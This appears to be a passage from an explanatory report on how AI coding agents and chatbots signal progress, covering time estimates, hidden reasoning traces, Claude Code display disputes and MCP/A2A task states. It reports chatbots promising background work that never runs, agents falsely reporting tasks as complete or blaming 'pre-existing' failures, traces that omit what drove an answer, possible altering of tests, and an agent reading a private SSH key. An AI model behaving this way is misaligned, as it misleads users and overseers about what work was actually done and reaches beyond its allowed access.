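A model also has difficulty estimating how many minutes it needs, because it does not observe time while it generates text. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code that take 4 seconds to generate on a data-center chip and 20 seconds on a consumer one. The prompt does not specify which chip the model is running on. But the model has learned from its training data how long people take to do tasks.

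Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how long they would need for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times. GPT-5 also did badly when it only had to say which of two tasks would take longer. In 11 pairs where the task labeled as harder was faster, it chose correctly twice.

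Newer agents do better but still make large errors. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three of them on 222 tasks, from exam questions to software projects. Each agent predicted how long it would take on a task, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
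| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8 times |

If a forecast is off by a factor of 2.9, a run predicted to take 15 minutes could take 5 minutes or 44. Some of this error comes from chance differences between runs, since each agent did each task only once without a time limit.

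The forecasts were still informative, because longer tasks generally received longer ones. Sol's forecasts were on average about three times the actual time for both short and long tasks, so a product could remove much of their error by dividing by three. It would have to recalculate that divisor whenever the model or its speed changed.

These agents overestimated how long they would take, while the agents in *BAGEN* underestimated the resources they needed. Both errors could occur together if an agent expects too little work but also expects each part to take nearly as long as it would take a person. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

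Agents are much better at reporting time already spent if they can see a clock. Sol's estimates of how long its finished runs had taken were typically off by 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the typical error rose to more than five times. A product can avoid the problem by displaying its own timer.

### Setting the total in advance

A product can also set the total in advance by giving the model a token limit. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a reasoning model to keep to a length stated in its prompt. If the limit is 4,000 tokens, a progress bar can show 25% at token 1,000. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues object that the right length may be impossible to judge from the question, so a model that could have solved the problem with more tokens may stop with a wrong answer.

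Some agents keep to a time limit fairly well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the same three agents to work on each task for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, so a countdown would have been fairly accurate for it. Sol finished that close in 39% of its runs and Fable in 4%.

It would not have shown whether Astra was still doing useful work. The researchers could classify 158 of its runs. After it appeared to have finished, the agent rechecked earlier work in 74 of them and ran a sleep command in 14. Extra time also seldom improved the result. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same with its longest time allowance as with its shortest, which was typically a sixteenth as long.

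### "Almost done thinking"

Claude Code now displays messages that sound like progress estimates. Anthropic introduced them in stages in April 2026. The April 14 version showed hints sooner during long periods of thinking, according to ClaudeWorld's *Claude Code v2.1.107 Release Notes* (2026). A day later, Anthropic added rotating progress hints (ClaudeWorld, *Claude Code v2.1.109 Release Notes*, 2026). The April 20 release moved the hints next to the spinner, with the wording "still thinking", "thinking more" and "almost done thinking" (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.116*).

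The release notes call this "progress" but give no basis for it, and Anthropic does not appear to have published how the software chooses between the messages. Users therefore have no documented reason to treat "almost done thinking" as a forecast. Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.116* (2026), an unofficial Japanese summary, says the messages let users see at once whether Claude is processing. The release notes do not support that claim either, and in the earlier faulty-proxy case, Claude Code's status words kept changing while no response arrived.

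Cursor, another coding tool, shows a similar message, and its trigger is documented. A reply in the forum thread *“taking longer than expected...”. almost every conversation* explains that it appears when the first token has not arrived before a timeout. The cause may be a slow provider, a stalled stream or a fault in the editor. The message does not identify which, but a user who knows the trigger can at least conclude that no answer text has arrived yet.

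Users could test Claude Code's messages by recording when each one appears and when the thinking ends. If "almost done thinking" is a useful forecast, the time left after it appears should be short and fairly consistent, and the message should predict the end better than elapsed time alone.

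## Do the model's own words tell the user what it is doing?

Software can time a tool call or count tokens without relying on the model's description of its work, but much of what users read during a wait is text the model wrote. This text consists of the reasoning trace and messages to the user, such as "I'm running the tests now" or "The fix is done". The trace may leave out what led to the answer, and a message may describe work that never took place.

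### From open traces to hidden ones

When OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw trace and showed ChatGPT users a summary instead. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor the raw trace for signs of misbehavior, which meant letting the model write things the company would not want to show users. It also cited the user experience and its competitive advantage. Rivals can train their models on another model's traces, a practice called *distillation*.

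The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its full trace visible and its weights free to download. A month later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also showed its raw thinking. But Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. It said at the time that a smaller model would condense only the longest thought processes, about 5% of the total. Google also replaced Gemini's raw thoughts with summaries that spring.

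In October 2025, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers who needed the full traces of Claude 4 models could still ask the sales team. The company's current guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, states that no display setting returns the raw trace. Developers can choose between three settings:

- **Summarized** returns a summary written by a different model from the one doing the thinking.
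- **Omitted** returns an empty thinking block. This is the default on Opus 4.7 and newer models.
- **Updates**, a test feature, hides the reasoning but returns short progress notes that some models write between tool calls.

In just over a year, new Claude models went from showing developers the full reasoning trace by default to showing a summary, and then to showing no reasoning text.

Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse of the raw trace, and that omitting the text altogether lets the answer start sooner because the server doesn't have to stream the thinking first. Omitting the text doesn't make the request cheaper, since Anthropic charges for every thinking token whether or not it is shown. The technology site All Things How warned developers that if a product normally streams reasoning, the default setting, which omits it, will look like a long pause. Omission can therefore make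 the wait look more like a crash, even though it shortens it.

Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic send developers an encrypted copy of the trace. The developer's program cannot read it but returns it with the next request so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests. People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can still read everything it writes.

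### The dispute over Claude Code's hidden thinking

In early 2026, Anthropic began hiding the thinking text in Claude Code by default. That April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted a long complaint on GitHub. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that since February Claude had been ignoring instructions, suggesting incorrect fixes and claiming to have completed tasks it had not completed.

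Her evidence came from an analysis of months of her team's logs, covering 6,852 sessions, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, according to Paxton's *Claude Code Lost Its Thinking Budget*. Over about a week, the share of thinking blocks with hidden text rose from 1.5% to 100%. The analysis, which Claude itself wrote up, linked this rise to Claude Code's shift from researching a problem first to editing code first.

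Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News. He called the setting "a UI-only change" that did not affect how the model thought. He wrote that Anthropic hid the text because most people did not look at it, and that skipping the summaries reduced latency. With the setting on, the logs on a user's computer contain no thinking text, and he suggested that Claude may have mistaken the missing text for a lack of thinking when it analyzed them.

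The analysis had also estimated that the depth of Claude's thinking fell by about 67% by late February. Cherny named two other changes that could have affected it. On February 9, Claude Code began letting the new Opus 4.6 model decide how long to think. On March 3, Anthropic lowered the default *effort*, the setting for how much work the model puts into a response, to medium. Only the first change came early enough to explain a drop in February.

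Users could not read the thinking to see who was right. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own session logs and finding a 600-character signature but no text. The signature held the encrypted reasoning, and only Anthropic had the key. Users could switch summaries back on, but they couldn't tell from a summary's length how much the model had thought.

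Billed token counts include hidden thinking, so they offer a rough check. A developer could run the same tasks many times with the thinking shown and hidden, then compare the token counts and the quality of the results. If both were about the same, that would support Cherny's account of the setting. Laurenzo's logs don't allow this comparison because several changes happened within weeks of each other.

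Many users suspected that Anthropic had cut back Claude's reasoning to save money or computing capacity. Axios reported in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) that Anthropic confirmed changing the default level of reasoning but denied that a shortage of computing power was the cause. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Later in April, Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three changes had made the product worse. One was the lower effort setting, which made the model think less. Anthropic had introduced it because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen to users. It reversed the change on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers.

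The second was a bug introduced on March 26. Claude Code was supposed to delete old thinking once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it then kept deleting thinking at every turn. Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's staff missed the bug partly because a separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The third change, a limit on the length of Claude's messages, came on April 16, after Laurenzo's complaint.

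Cherny could therefore be right about the display setting, and Laurenzo right that the product had become worse. Anthropic's explanation does not cover the decline she reported in February, because the earliest of the three changes dates from March. In another Hacker News exchange with bcherny, a reader understood him to be acknowledging a further fault, that the model reasoned too little when it set the length of its own reasoning.

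### Does the trace reflect what drove the answer?

A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers asked the models questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude's traces did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%, figures that a reader quoted in reply to bcherny. Most of these traces left out something that had influenced the answer.

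A trace that does not mention an influence is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose a hint drives 300 of a model's 1,000 answers, and the trace mentions it in only 75 of those cases. The other 225 traces don't mention the hint, and neither do the 700 from answers that did not depend on it. Someone who reads a trace with no mention of the hint should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that it drove the answer only from 30% to 24% (225/925).

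These figures come from models released in early 2025, and the test covers a situation in which a model can easily bypass the trace by adopting a suggested answer without working anything out. The written steps probably matter more in a long calculation, where later steps use the results of earlier ones.

A March bug in Claude Code deleted Claude's earlier thinking traces, and the agent began repeating itself and making odd tool choices. The traces had evidently been helping to guide its work, even if they were not a complete account of its reasons.

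Readers of the Hacker News thread disagreed about how useful traces are. One stopped Claude whenever its thinking headed in the wrong direction. Another often noticed from the trace that he had left something out of his instructions. A third had seen Claude write "confusing off-track nonsense" in its thinking and then take the correct action anyway, so interrupting it would have been a mistake.

### Activity is easier to show than reasons

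A user who only wants to know whether the system is working does not need a faithful trace. If new text keeps arriving and addresses new parts of the problem, the model is active, even if the text omits the real reason for the eventual answer. To learn why an agent deleted a file or rejected an application, however, a user needs a trace that includes whatever influenced that decision.

The display settings differ in how well they serve these purposes.

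| What the user sees | Is the model producing text? | Is it looping? | Why did it make a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Yes, as it happens | A careful reader can often tell | Some reasons, possibly not the ones that mattered |
| Summary by another model | Usually, with a small delay | Harder to tell if the summary merges repeated passages | The same reasons with less detail |
| No thinking text | Unknown until the next visible output | No way to tell | Only what the final answer offers |
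| Progress notes between tool calls | Only when a note appears | Repeated notes may be a clue | The stated reason for the next step |

A commenter in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output*, a discussion of McCanna's post, complained that hidden reasoning makes it impossible to know whether a model is "doomlooping" and wasting tokens. The commenter also worried that if an attacker planted instructions that influenced the hidden reasoning, a summary might not reveal them.

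Asking the model afterward is not a reliable substitute for reading the trace. Older Claude models keep their thinking only for the turn in progress. Newer ones keep it for longer, but some model switches discard it. For example, if a user switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 mid-conversation, Opus 5.5 cannot read the earlier reasoning. If the user then asks why the agent edited a file before the switch, Opus 5.5 has to infer an explanation from the visible record. That explanation may be sensible but may not match Fable 5.1's reasons for the edit.

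### Promises to keep working

In an ordinary chatbot, the model runs only while it is producing a reply. It can still end a reply by promising to work on the task for a few hours and then report back. The promise does not start any process, so nothing runs until the user writes again.

In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Andrew says that GPT-4o many times promised to return with finished code but never did. When he asked about it, the model gave what he called nonsense answers and assured him that it would behave better in future. Another user's workaround was to tell ChatGPT that a few hours had passed and that they were ready to see its work. If that produced a result, the model almost certainly did the work after receiving this message, since it had not been running during the hours before.

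TechRadar's *I can't actually keep working on a long manual task like this* describes a journalist's experience with ChatGPT, which repeatedly implied that it was working in the background and later said that it could not, except in its separate agent mode. The article suggests that the model is so inclined to be helpful that it avoids saying no. Another possible cause is that its training data contains many messages from people who promised to do something later and were able to do it.

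In this failure, no task is running, so none of the six states behind a spinner applies and a watchdog has no process to monitor. The screen may correctly show no activity indicator and an empty box ready for the next message, but a user who believes the promise may still wait for hours.

OpenAI appears to have tried to prevent such promises through the *system prompt*, the instructions a product gives its model before the conversation starts. A supposed copy from August 2025, reproduced in Mintlify's *GPT-5*, states that the model is "incapable of performing work asynchronously or in the background to deliver later". It also forbids the model from telling users to wait or estimating how long future work will take. The copy may not be genuine. Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) reports that Hacker News users questioned the authenticity of the leaked GPT-5 prompt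 and suggested that it could be a decoy.

A complete ban suits only products that cannot work in the background, and some now can. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains how to set up a task that runs later, such as a notification when a package arrives. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, written for developers using GPT-6.2, describes a background mode in which a request can take up to two or eight hours. When ChatGPT says "I'll let you know when your package arrives," the truth of that statement depends on whether it has created a task, which the user can check on the Scheduled page.

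A real background task can also stop without finishing. Claude Code's /loop command repeats a job. In a cloud session, its timer runs inside a *container*, a temporary computing environment, and stops when the container does. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) added a note about this to the confirmation message, and an offer to set up a loop that keeps running after the container stops. It also changed loops in which Claude chooses when to run next. These now end if Claude finishes a turn without scheduling another, so a user who expects another round may never get one. Previously, the software scheduled a fallback.

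### Reports of finished work

False reports of completion are harder to notice than empty promises, because the agent has usually done some work. It may have changed the right file without fixing the fault, or fixed two of three faults and reported all three as solved. The run ends normally, so a monitor that only detects stalls won't flag it.

Laurenzo complained that Claude Code falsely reported success, among other problems, but PC Gamer doesn't give a rate. Wei and colleagues found false reports of success in a considerable share of failed runs, which is different from the share of success reports that are false. Two hypothetical agents, each given 100 tasks, show why the difference matters.

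| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually completed | 80 | 95 |
| Failed tasks reported as complete | 10 | 5 |
| Failed tasks reported as failures | 10 | 0 |
| Share of completion reports that are false | 10/90 = 11% | 5/100 = 5% |
| Share of failures reported as complete | 10/20 = 50% | 5/5 = 100% |

*Both agents report every completed task as complete.*

A user can trust "done" more when it comes from Agent B, since only 5% of its reports are false. But Agent B never reports a failure, so the user has to find all five failures without help. A benchmark that published only one of the two rates could make either agent look more honest, depending on which rate it published.

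A coding agent may wrongly declare its work complete by dismissing the remaining test failures as "pre-existing", meaning that the faults were there before it started. One developer in the Hacker News thread had written software that interrupts Claude whenever this phrase appears in its thinking, because in his experience the claim was never true. Another replied that Claude had correctly identified pre-existing faults in his projects. A user can check the claim by running the same tests on the code as it was before the agent changed anything.

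The user can check most completion reports by looking for evidence from a source other than the agent. A test result recorded by the testing software is better evidence than the agent's description of it, but the user should also check that the agent didn't alter the tests.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the company's Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that followed it would not tell the user it was working in the background when it wasn't.

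The Spec applies the same idea to memory. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model must not claim to have saved, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows it has. Saying "I've saved that" without calling the tool that saves it is much like promising work that no process will do.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which the model should make its actions legible, support people who want to correct it or shut it down, and report any evidence that oversight has been compromised. Mowshowitz regretted a change to another principle, which says a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. That principle is now at the user level, where the user can explicitly override it.

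Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets similar expectations. Claude should not lie about itself or its reasoning, and it should be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is and what mistakes it made. Because Claude can work much faster than people, it should also take active steps to keep its work open to human oversight. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI as relying on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic as emphasizing character.

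These documents set goals for the models but do not show how they behave. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". An evaluation on OpenAI's alignment blog found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also reported improvements in honesty and transparency. But these scores cover many kinds of behavior, from handling sensitive situations to following the right instructions, so they do not measure how often a progress report is false. They also predate the GPT-6 models.

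### Notes for the person watching

Developers can also ask for useful messages during a task. Anthropic describes a *progress update* as a note on what the model has just found and what it will do next, written for the person watching. In its guide's example, an agent is investigating a login test that fails after an hour. The agent writes that a retry never refreshes an expired token, and that it will now edit the file auth.py to add the refresh.

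Such a note is much more useful than "almost done thinking" because the user can check parts of it. The next tool call should edit auth.py, and the changed file should contain a refresh. If the next three notes repeated the same finding and the file had not changed, the user would have good reason to suspect a loop.

Anthropic returns a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two, so the user does not see the model's exact words. The model writes at most one note before each tool call and may write none. Anthropic warns that models write fewer notes at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls. Users often wait longest during these runs, so developers who depend on the notes may have to ask for them in their instructions to the model.

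When a response reaches a length limit soon after a tool call, the user may see a fixed sentence instead of an update. The sentence says that this part of the response was interrupted before it finished, so the user can tell that the model has stopped, which they could not learn from the earlier notes.

Limiting what a model writes to the user can affect its work. The third change that Anthropic blamed for Claude Code's problems was an instruction to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task required more detail, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of testing, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20. The drop may have occurred because the model also uses these messages as working notes, since they stay in its history and it can read them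 at later steps.

A mid-task message can also be a request for a decision. OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait if it isn't sure what the user wants. "Next, I could update the database" looks much like a progress update, but the agent won't update it until the user replies.

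## Which interface designs make the work legible?

A display helps a user decide whether to wait only if it changes when the state of the work changes. Many displays do not change in this way, including some that show a lot of information.

### One hung tool on three screens

In this invented example, the owner of a small shop asks an agent to clean up her customer list and load it into a new mailing service. The agent reads the list's 2,140 rows and removes duplicates, leaving 1,985. At 1 minute 40 seconds, it starts a tool that checks postal addresses in batches of 100, at about ten seconds a batch. The ninth batch comes back at 3 minutes 10 seconds, and then the tool hangs permanently, but its connection stays open and the agent keeps waiting. The owner looks at the screen at six minutes.

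| Display | What the owner sees at 6:00 |
|---|---|
| Spinner | A turning circle and "Working... 6:00" |
| Full log | 30 lines, each reading "connection alive" |
| Plan | **Done:** read list (2,140 rows); remove duplicates (1,985 left, open file) <br>**Now:** check addresses, 900 of 1,985. Last result 2 min 50 s ago, usually every 10 s <br>**Next:** upload; report back |

The spinner would look the same if the tool were healthy. The log contains the evidence the owner needs, but the software has added a "connection alive" line every five seconds since the last batch, and those 34 lines have pushed the last real result off her 30-line screen. The plan shows that result and its age on one line.

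The plan also shows *milestones*, completed steps that the user can check. For example, the owner can open the cleaned file and count its rows. Milestones are reliable only if the software ticks off a step when the tool returns a result. If the model ticks off its own steps, the list can be as wrong as any other report the model writes.

Here is how well each display would let the owner recognize the six states that can lie behind a spinner.

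| State | Spinner | Full log | Plan with milestones and time of last event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | No | Yes, if it records model calls | Yes, if it separates thinking from tool use |
| Running a slow tool | No | Shows that the call has not returned | Yes while results keep arriving, otherwise uncertain |
| Waiting for the user | No | Yes, but the question may scroll away | Yes, with the question beside the step |
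| Looping | No | Often, if she notices the repeats | Partly: events continue but milestones stop |
| Disconnected or crashed | No | Partly: "alive" lines can hide a dead tool | Partly: the last event gets older |
| Finished but not displayed | No | Only if the log is up to date | Only if the display asks the server again |

Even the plan doesn't prove that the tool has hung, because the address service could be overloaded. But the silence has lasted 17 times as long as the usual gap, which is a good reason to act. If the tool returned everything at the end, the owner would have much less evidence, because the plan could show only that the check had been running for 4 minutes 20 seconds.

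If the plan lets her restart one step, a wrong guess also wastes less time. Under the earlier rule, she should stop when the chance of a stall exceeds *L*/(*L* + *W*), where *L* is the time lost by stopping healthy work and *W* is the time lost by leaving a stall alone. Suppose she would next look in five minutes. With the spinner, she can only cancel the whole run and lose six minutes of work, so she needs to be at least 55% sure (6/11) that it has stalled. If the 900 results are saved and she can restart only the address check, she risks at most the 2 minutes 50 seconds spent on the current batch. The threshold falls to 36%, and the plan gives her better evidence of whether the work has stalled.

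### Yocco's method for choosing what to show

A real agent may produce hundreds of events, and designers have to decide which ones belong in a plan like this. Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (Smashing Magazine, April 2026) proposes a method meant to avoid both a "Black Box" that hides everything and a "Data Dump" that streams every log line until users stop reading.

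His *decision node audit* brings designers, engineers and a subject expert together to draw every step between the request and the result. They mark each point where the software stops following fixed rules and makes a best guess, often with a confidence score. In a contract review tool, turning a PDF into text follows fixed rules, but finding the liability clause takes a guess because every law firm words it differently. The team then writes a message for that moment, telling the lawyer that the tool is comparing the text with standard clauses to find potential risks.

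An *impact/risk matrix* then sorts the decisions by how much they matter and whether the user can undo them. Renaming a file needs only a log entry or a brief notice. Before deleting a server, the agent should show what it intends to do and wait for permission.

The examples in between are less convincing. Yocco lists archiving an email as irreversible, but most email programs can restore an archived message. Yocco also lists sending a draft to a client as reversible, but the sender can't take back what the client has read. A team that uses the matrix should test whether the undo button restores the earlier state.

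Yocco's main example is an insurance company he calls Meridian. Customers uploaded photos of a damaged car and a police report, then saw "Calculating Claim Status" for about a minute. Some doubted that the AI had looked at the police report. The audit found three steps that involved guesswork: assessing the photos, reviewing the police report and verifying the policy coverage. The team gave each step a message.

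The system logged more than 50 events per claim, and the team used the matrix to hide most of them. The team hid a routine server check but kept the comparison of the repair estimate with the car's book value, because the comparison affects the payout.

Yocco writes that the new messages restored users' confidence, although the wait was just as long. He gives no measurements of their confidence or of whether they became better at spotting a mistake or a stall, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works.

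The audit can also miss tools that make no guesses, even though they can hang too. The address checker in the shop owner's run looks up addresses by fixed rules, so it contains no decision node, and a team that followed only the audit might give it no message.

Another part of Yocco's method, the *"Wait, Why?" test*, is more likely to find the gap. A user thinks aloud while watching the agent, and the researcher notes the time of every question, such as "Is it stuck?" In a study of a healthcare scheduling assistant, the screen stayed still for four seconds and participants asked whose calendar it was checking. The team changed the wait to show two messages, one after the other. Yocco reports that users then expressed less anxiety, but again gives no figures.

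### Four patterns and their weak points

In his May article, Yocco turns the chosen moments into interface patterns. A good status message, he suggests, combines an action, the specific item and any limits. "Searching for flights" becomes "scanning prices on Lufthansa and United for anything under $600", which also lets the user catch a wrong airline or budget early. The messages can appear in four kinds of display:

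- A **living breadcrumb** is a small status line for minor background work, which might change from "Reading email" to "Drafting reply".
- A **dynamic checklist** shows which steps are complete, in progress and pending, and suits important tasks such as money transfers.
- A **thinking toggle** opens a technical log for users who want one, after the developers have removed secrets such as security tokens.
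- An **audit trail** keeps a record of the work that the user can open after the task has ended.

Yocco argues that a checklist makes people more patient. If a currency conversion takes ten seconds longer than expected, the user can see which step is slow and assume it is complicated. But the same user might be just as patient if the conversion had hung. The checklist also needs to show the time of the last event. Otherwise, the user may know which step is slow but not whether it has stalled.

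The audit trail helps the many people who don't watch the system work. Yocco describes insurance underwriters who produce fifty quotes a day and switch to their email while the system runs. If they expect a price of $500–600, they accept $550, but they want to know the reason for $900. They can't go back to a message that disappeared with the progress display, so they work out the quote by hand.

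He also recommends reporting partial success. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but found no rental car, a red "Request Failed" banner hides the two bookings, and a user who starts again might pay for them twice. When an outside service fails, the message should name it. "The Google Calendar connection is not responding" shows the user where to look, unlike "I could not check your calendar."

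### What the software underneath can report

A display can show these details only if the software underneath sends them. Yocco notes that engineers often tell him their system returns nothing more specific than "working". Two open standards now define what a long-running task can report.

The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) connects AI applications, called *clients*, to programs that provide outside tools, called *servers*. Its main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month when the project released a new version of the standard on July 28 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a status message that MCP can carry could reach many products.

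Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026) lets a client ask for updates on ordinary tool calls. Each update gives the progress so far as a number and can include a total, a short message or both, but the server may send no updates.

The progress number must rise with every update. This works for a count of items, such as 900 addresses, but a server can't honestly report that it is still running without new progress, because it would have to raise the number to send the message. The percentage complete can still fall if the total grows, as it does when an agent adds steps to its plan.

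Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs. The server immediately returns a task ID, and the client then polls for the task's status. The *Agent2Agent* protocol (A2A), which Google published in 2025, does a similar job when one agent hands work to another. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) describes the version finalized in March 2026.

MCP defines five task states, and Vaswani's *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (2026) lists the same five for the July release. Google Cloud's reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists nine task states for A2A. An application can show all of these states to the user in plain words.

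| MCP state | A2A state | What a screen can truthfully show |
|---|---|---|
| none | TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED | "Received" |
| working | TASK_STATE_WORKING | "In progress", with any message and its time |
| input_required | TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED | "Waiting for you", with the question |
| none | TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED | "Sign-in needed" |
| completed | TASK_STATE_COMPLETED | "Finished", but in MCP only after checking the result for an error |
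| failed | TASK_STATE_FAILED | "Stopped by an error", with the details |
| cancelled | TASK_STATE_CANCELED | "Canceled" |
| none | TASK_STATE_REJECTED | "The agent declined this task" |
| none | TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED | "Status unknown" |

The MCP state "completed" is easy to misread as success. MCP uses "failed" only for errors in the protocol itself. If a tool runs and returns "Failed to process request: invalid input", the task counts as completed, and a separate field marks the result as an error. A product that shows a green tick for every "completed" task will sometimes present a failure as a success.

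Neither protocol has a state for a stall, so reasoning, a slow tool, a loop and a hung tool can all appear as "working". The client needs additional details to tell them apart. An MCP task always includes the time of its last update and can include a status message, which the client may show to the user. A2A can similarly attach a message and a time to the status.

The shop owner's plan could therefore run on MCP. The server would send "900 of 1,985 addresses checked" with an update time of 3:10, and the client would calculate the usual time between updates from earlier batches. This only works if the server updates the time after every batch. In Vaswani's sample task, the last-update time still equals the creation time while the task is working, then changes when the task finishes 30 seconds after it began. If the owner's server did the same, the screen would show 1:40 as the last event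 whether or not the tool had hung.

Polling replies also serve as a heartbeat, but they show only that the server is responding. The server can keep returning "working" long after the tool behind it has locked up.

A2A hides more by design. Ghumare explains that the agent receiving the work doesn't have to reveal its tools, memory or plan, so a user may see only the states and messages it sends. By default, a program that sends an A2A message waits until the task has ended or needs input. Ghumare considers this reasonable for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job. The program can instead ask for an immediate reply and then follow the task by polling, keeping a stream open or receiving notifications at a web address.

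### "Read 3 files"

Designers sometimes hide details that the software has. In early 2026, separately from its decision to hide Claude's thinking, Anthropic shortened what Claude Code showed about files. Sawers (2026) describes in *Claude Code hid file-access data* how earlier versions named each file the agent read, along with the number of lines. From version 2.1.20, users saw only a summary such as "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern". A developer known as Yoshi attacked the change in a blog post, *Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down*, and the argument spread to Hacker News in February.

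Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that Claude Code had outgrown its old display. At launch, he wrote, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or days. The resulting output could overwhelm a terminal, which has little space and only one font size and can be slow to draw text. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for more than a month, and he said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

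The objections about steering came from people who used the file names to catch mistakes early. One chief technology officer said that files containing the word "payment" might belong to a different part of the business. He wanted to know what Claude was reading "in the first 3 seconds", and once he saw that it was in the right place, he moved on to other work. Another user said that seeing the files had often helped them interrupt Claude with a little more context, which saved thousands of tokens.

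The objections about cost followed from this. One developer complained that they had to wait for the finished changes, and by then Claude had spent $5–10. A scientist described waiting five minutes for work they had to reject, then five hours for their usage quota to reset.

On security, a user reported seeing Claude Code read a private SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. The user had alerted Anthropic in January and would not have known the extent of the problem if the screen hadn't shown the file name. Another commenter called this the wrong kind of protection, because nobody can reliably catch one line in a stream of output and an agent could send the key to an attacker through an innocent-looking test program. A third replied that a weak warning is still better than none. The agent should not have been able to reach the key in the first place, but the display did reveal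 that it could.

The strongest objection came from a screen-reader user who is chief technology officer of an accessibility company. Sighted users can skip extra text, but a screen reader speaks every line in order. With the file names gone, the alternative was a verbose mode, which meant hearing the model's thinking, the output of helper agents and whole files. Left with either no information or all of it, the user wrote, "I lost the ability to trust the tool."

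Several people also asked how the count was useful, and one commenter suggested that Claude Code might as well show a spinner. Cherny said that the summary struck a balance and helped users understand what the model was doing. But a user who sees "Read 3 files" can't tell whether they are the right files or whether the agent keeps opening the same one, which could mean it is stuck in a loop.

Anthropic responded by changing the verbose mode, so that Claude Code now had three levels:

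1. The default still showed the short summary.
2. Verbose mode showed file names and search patterns, without the model's thinking.
3. Pressing Ctrl+O showed the thinking and other detailed output.

The second level was roughly what the critics had asked for, but many didn't realize it because "verbose" had always meant a large amount of text. Cherny admitted that Anthropic probably should have renamed it. The change also inconvenienced people who relied on the old verbose mode, including a developer whose scripts recorded its output. Cherny told the screen-reader user that in the new mode a screen reader would read out only the file names, as before. The user had also asked whether anyone on the development team used a screen reader, but Cherny did not answer.

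Other developers built their own solutions. One released claude-devtools, which reconstructs the file reads, edits and searches from logs that Claude Code stores on the user's computer. An unofficial patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, restores file names to the summary line. According to its description, Claude Code showed the names briefly while working and discarded them when the line collapsed.

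A product manager in the thread Boris Cherny had joined thought designers easily make this mistake if they don't know why users value a piece of information. Cherny's general argument is still partly right, because checking every file becomes less worthwhile as agents make fewer mistakes. Anthropic's Cat Wu told the developer Simon Willison that in the early days of Claude Code, she had to watch every step and often rejected what it proposed.

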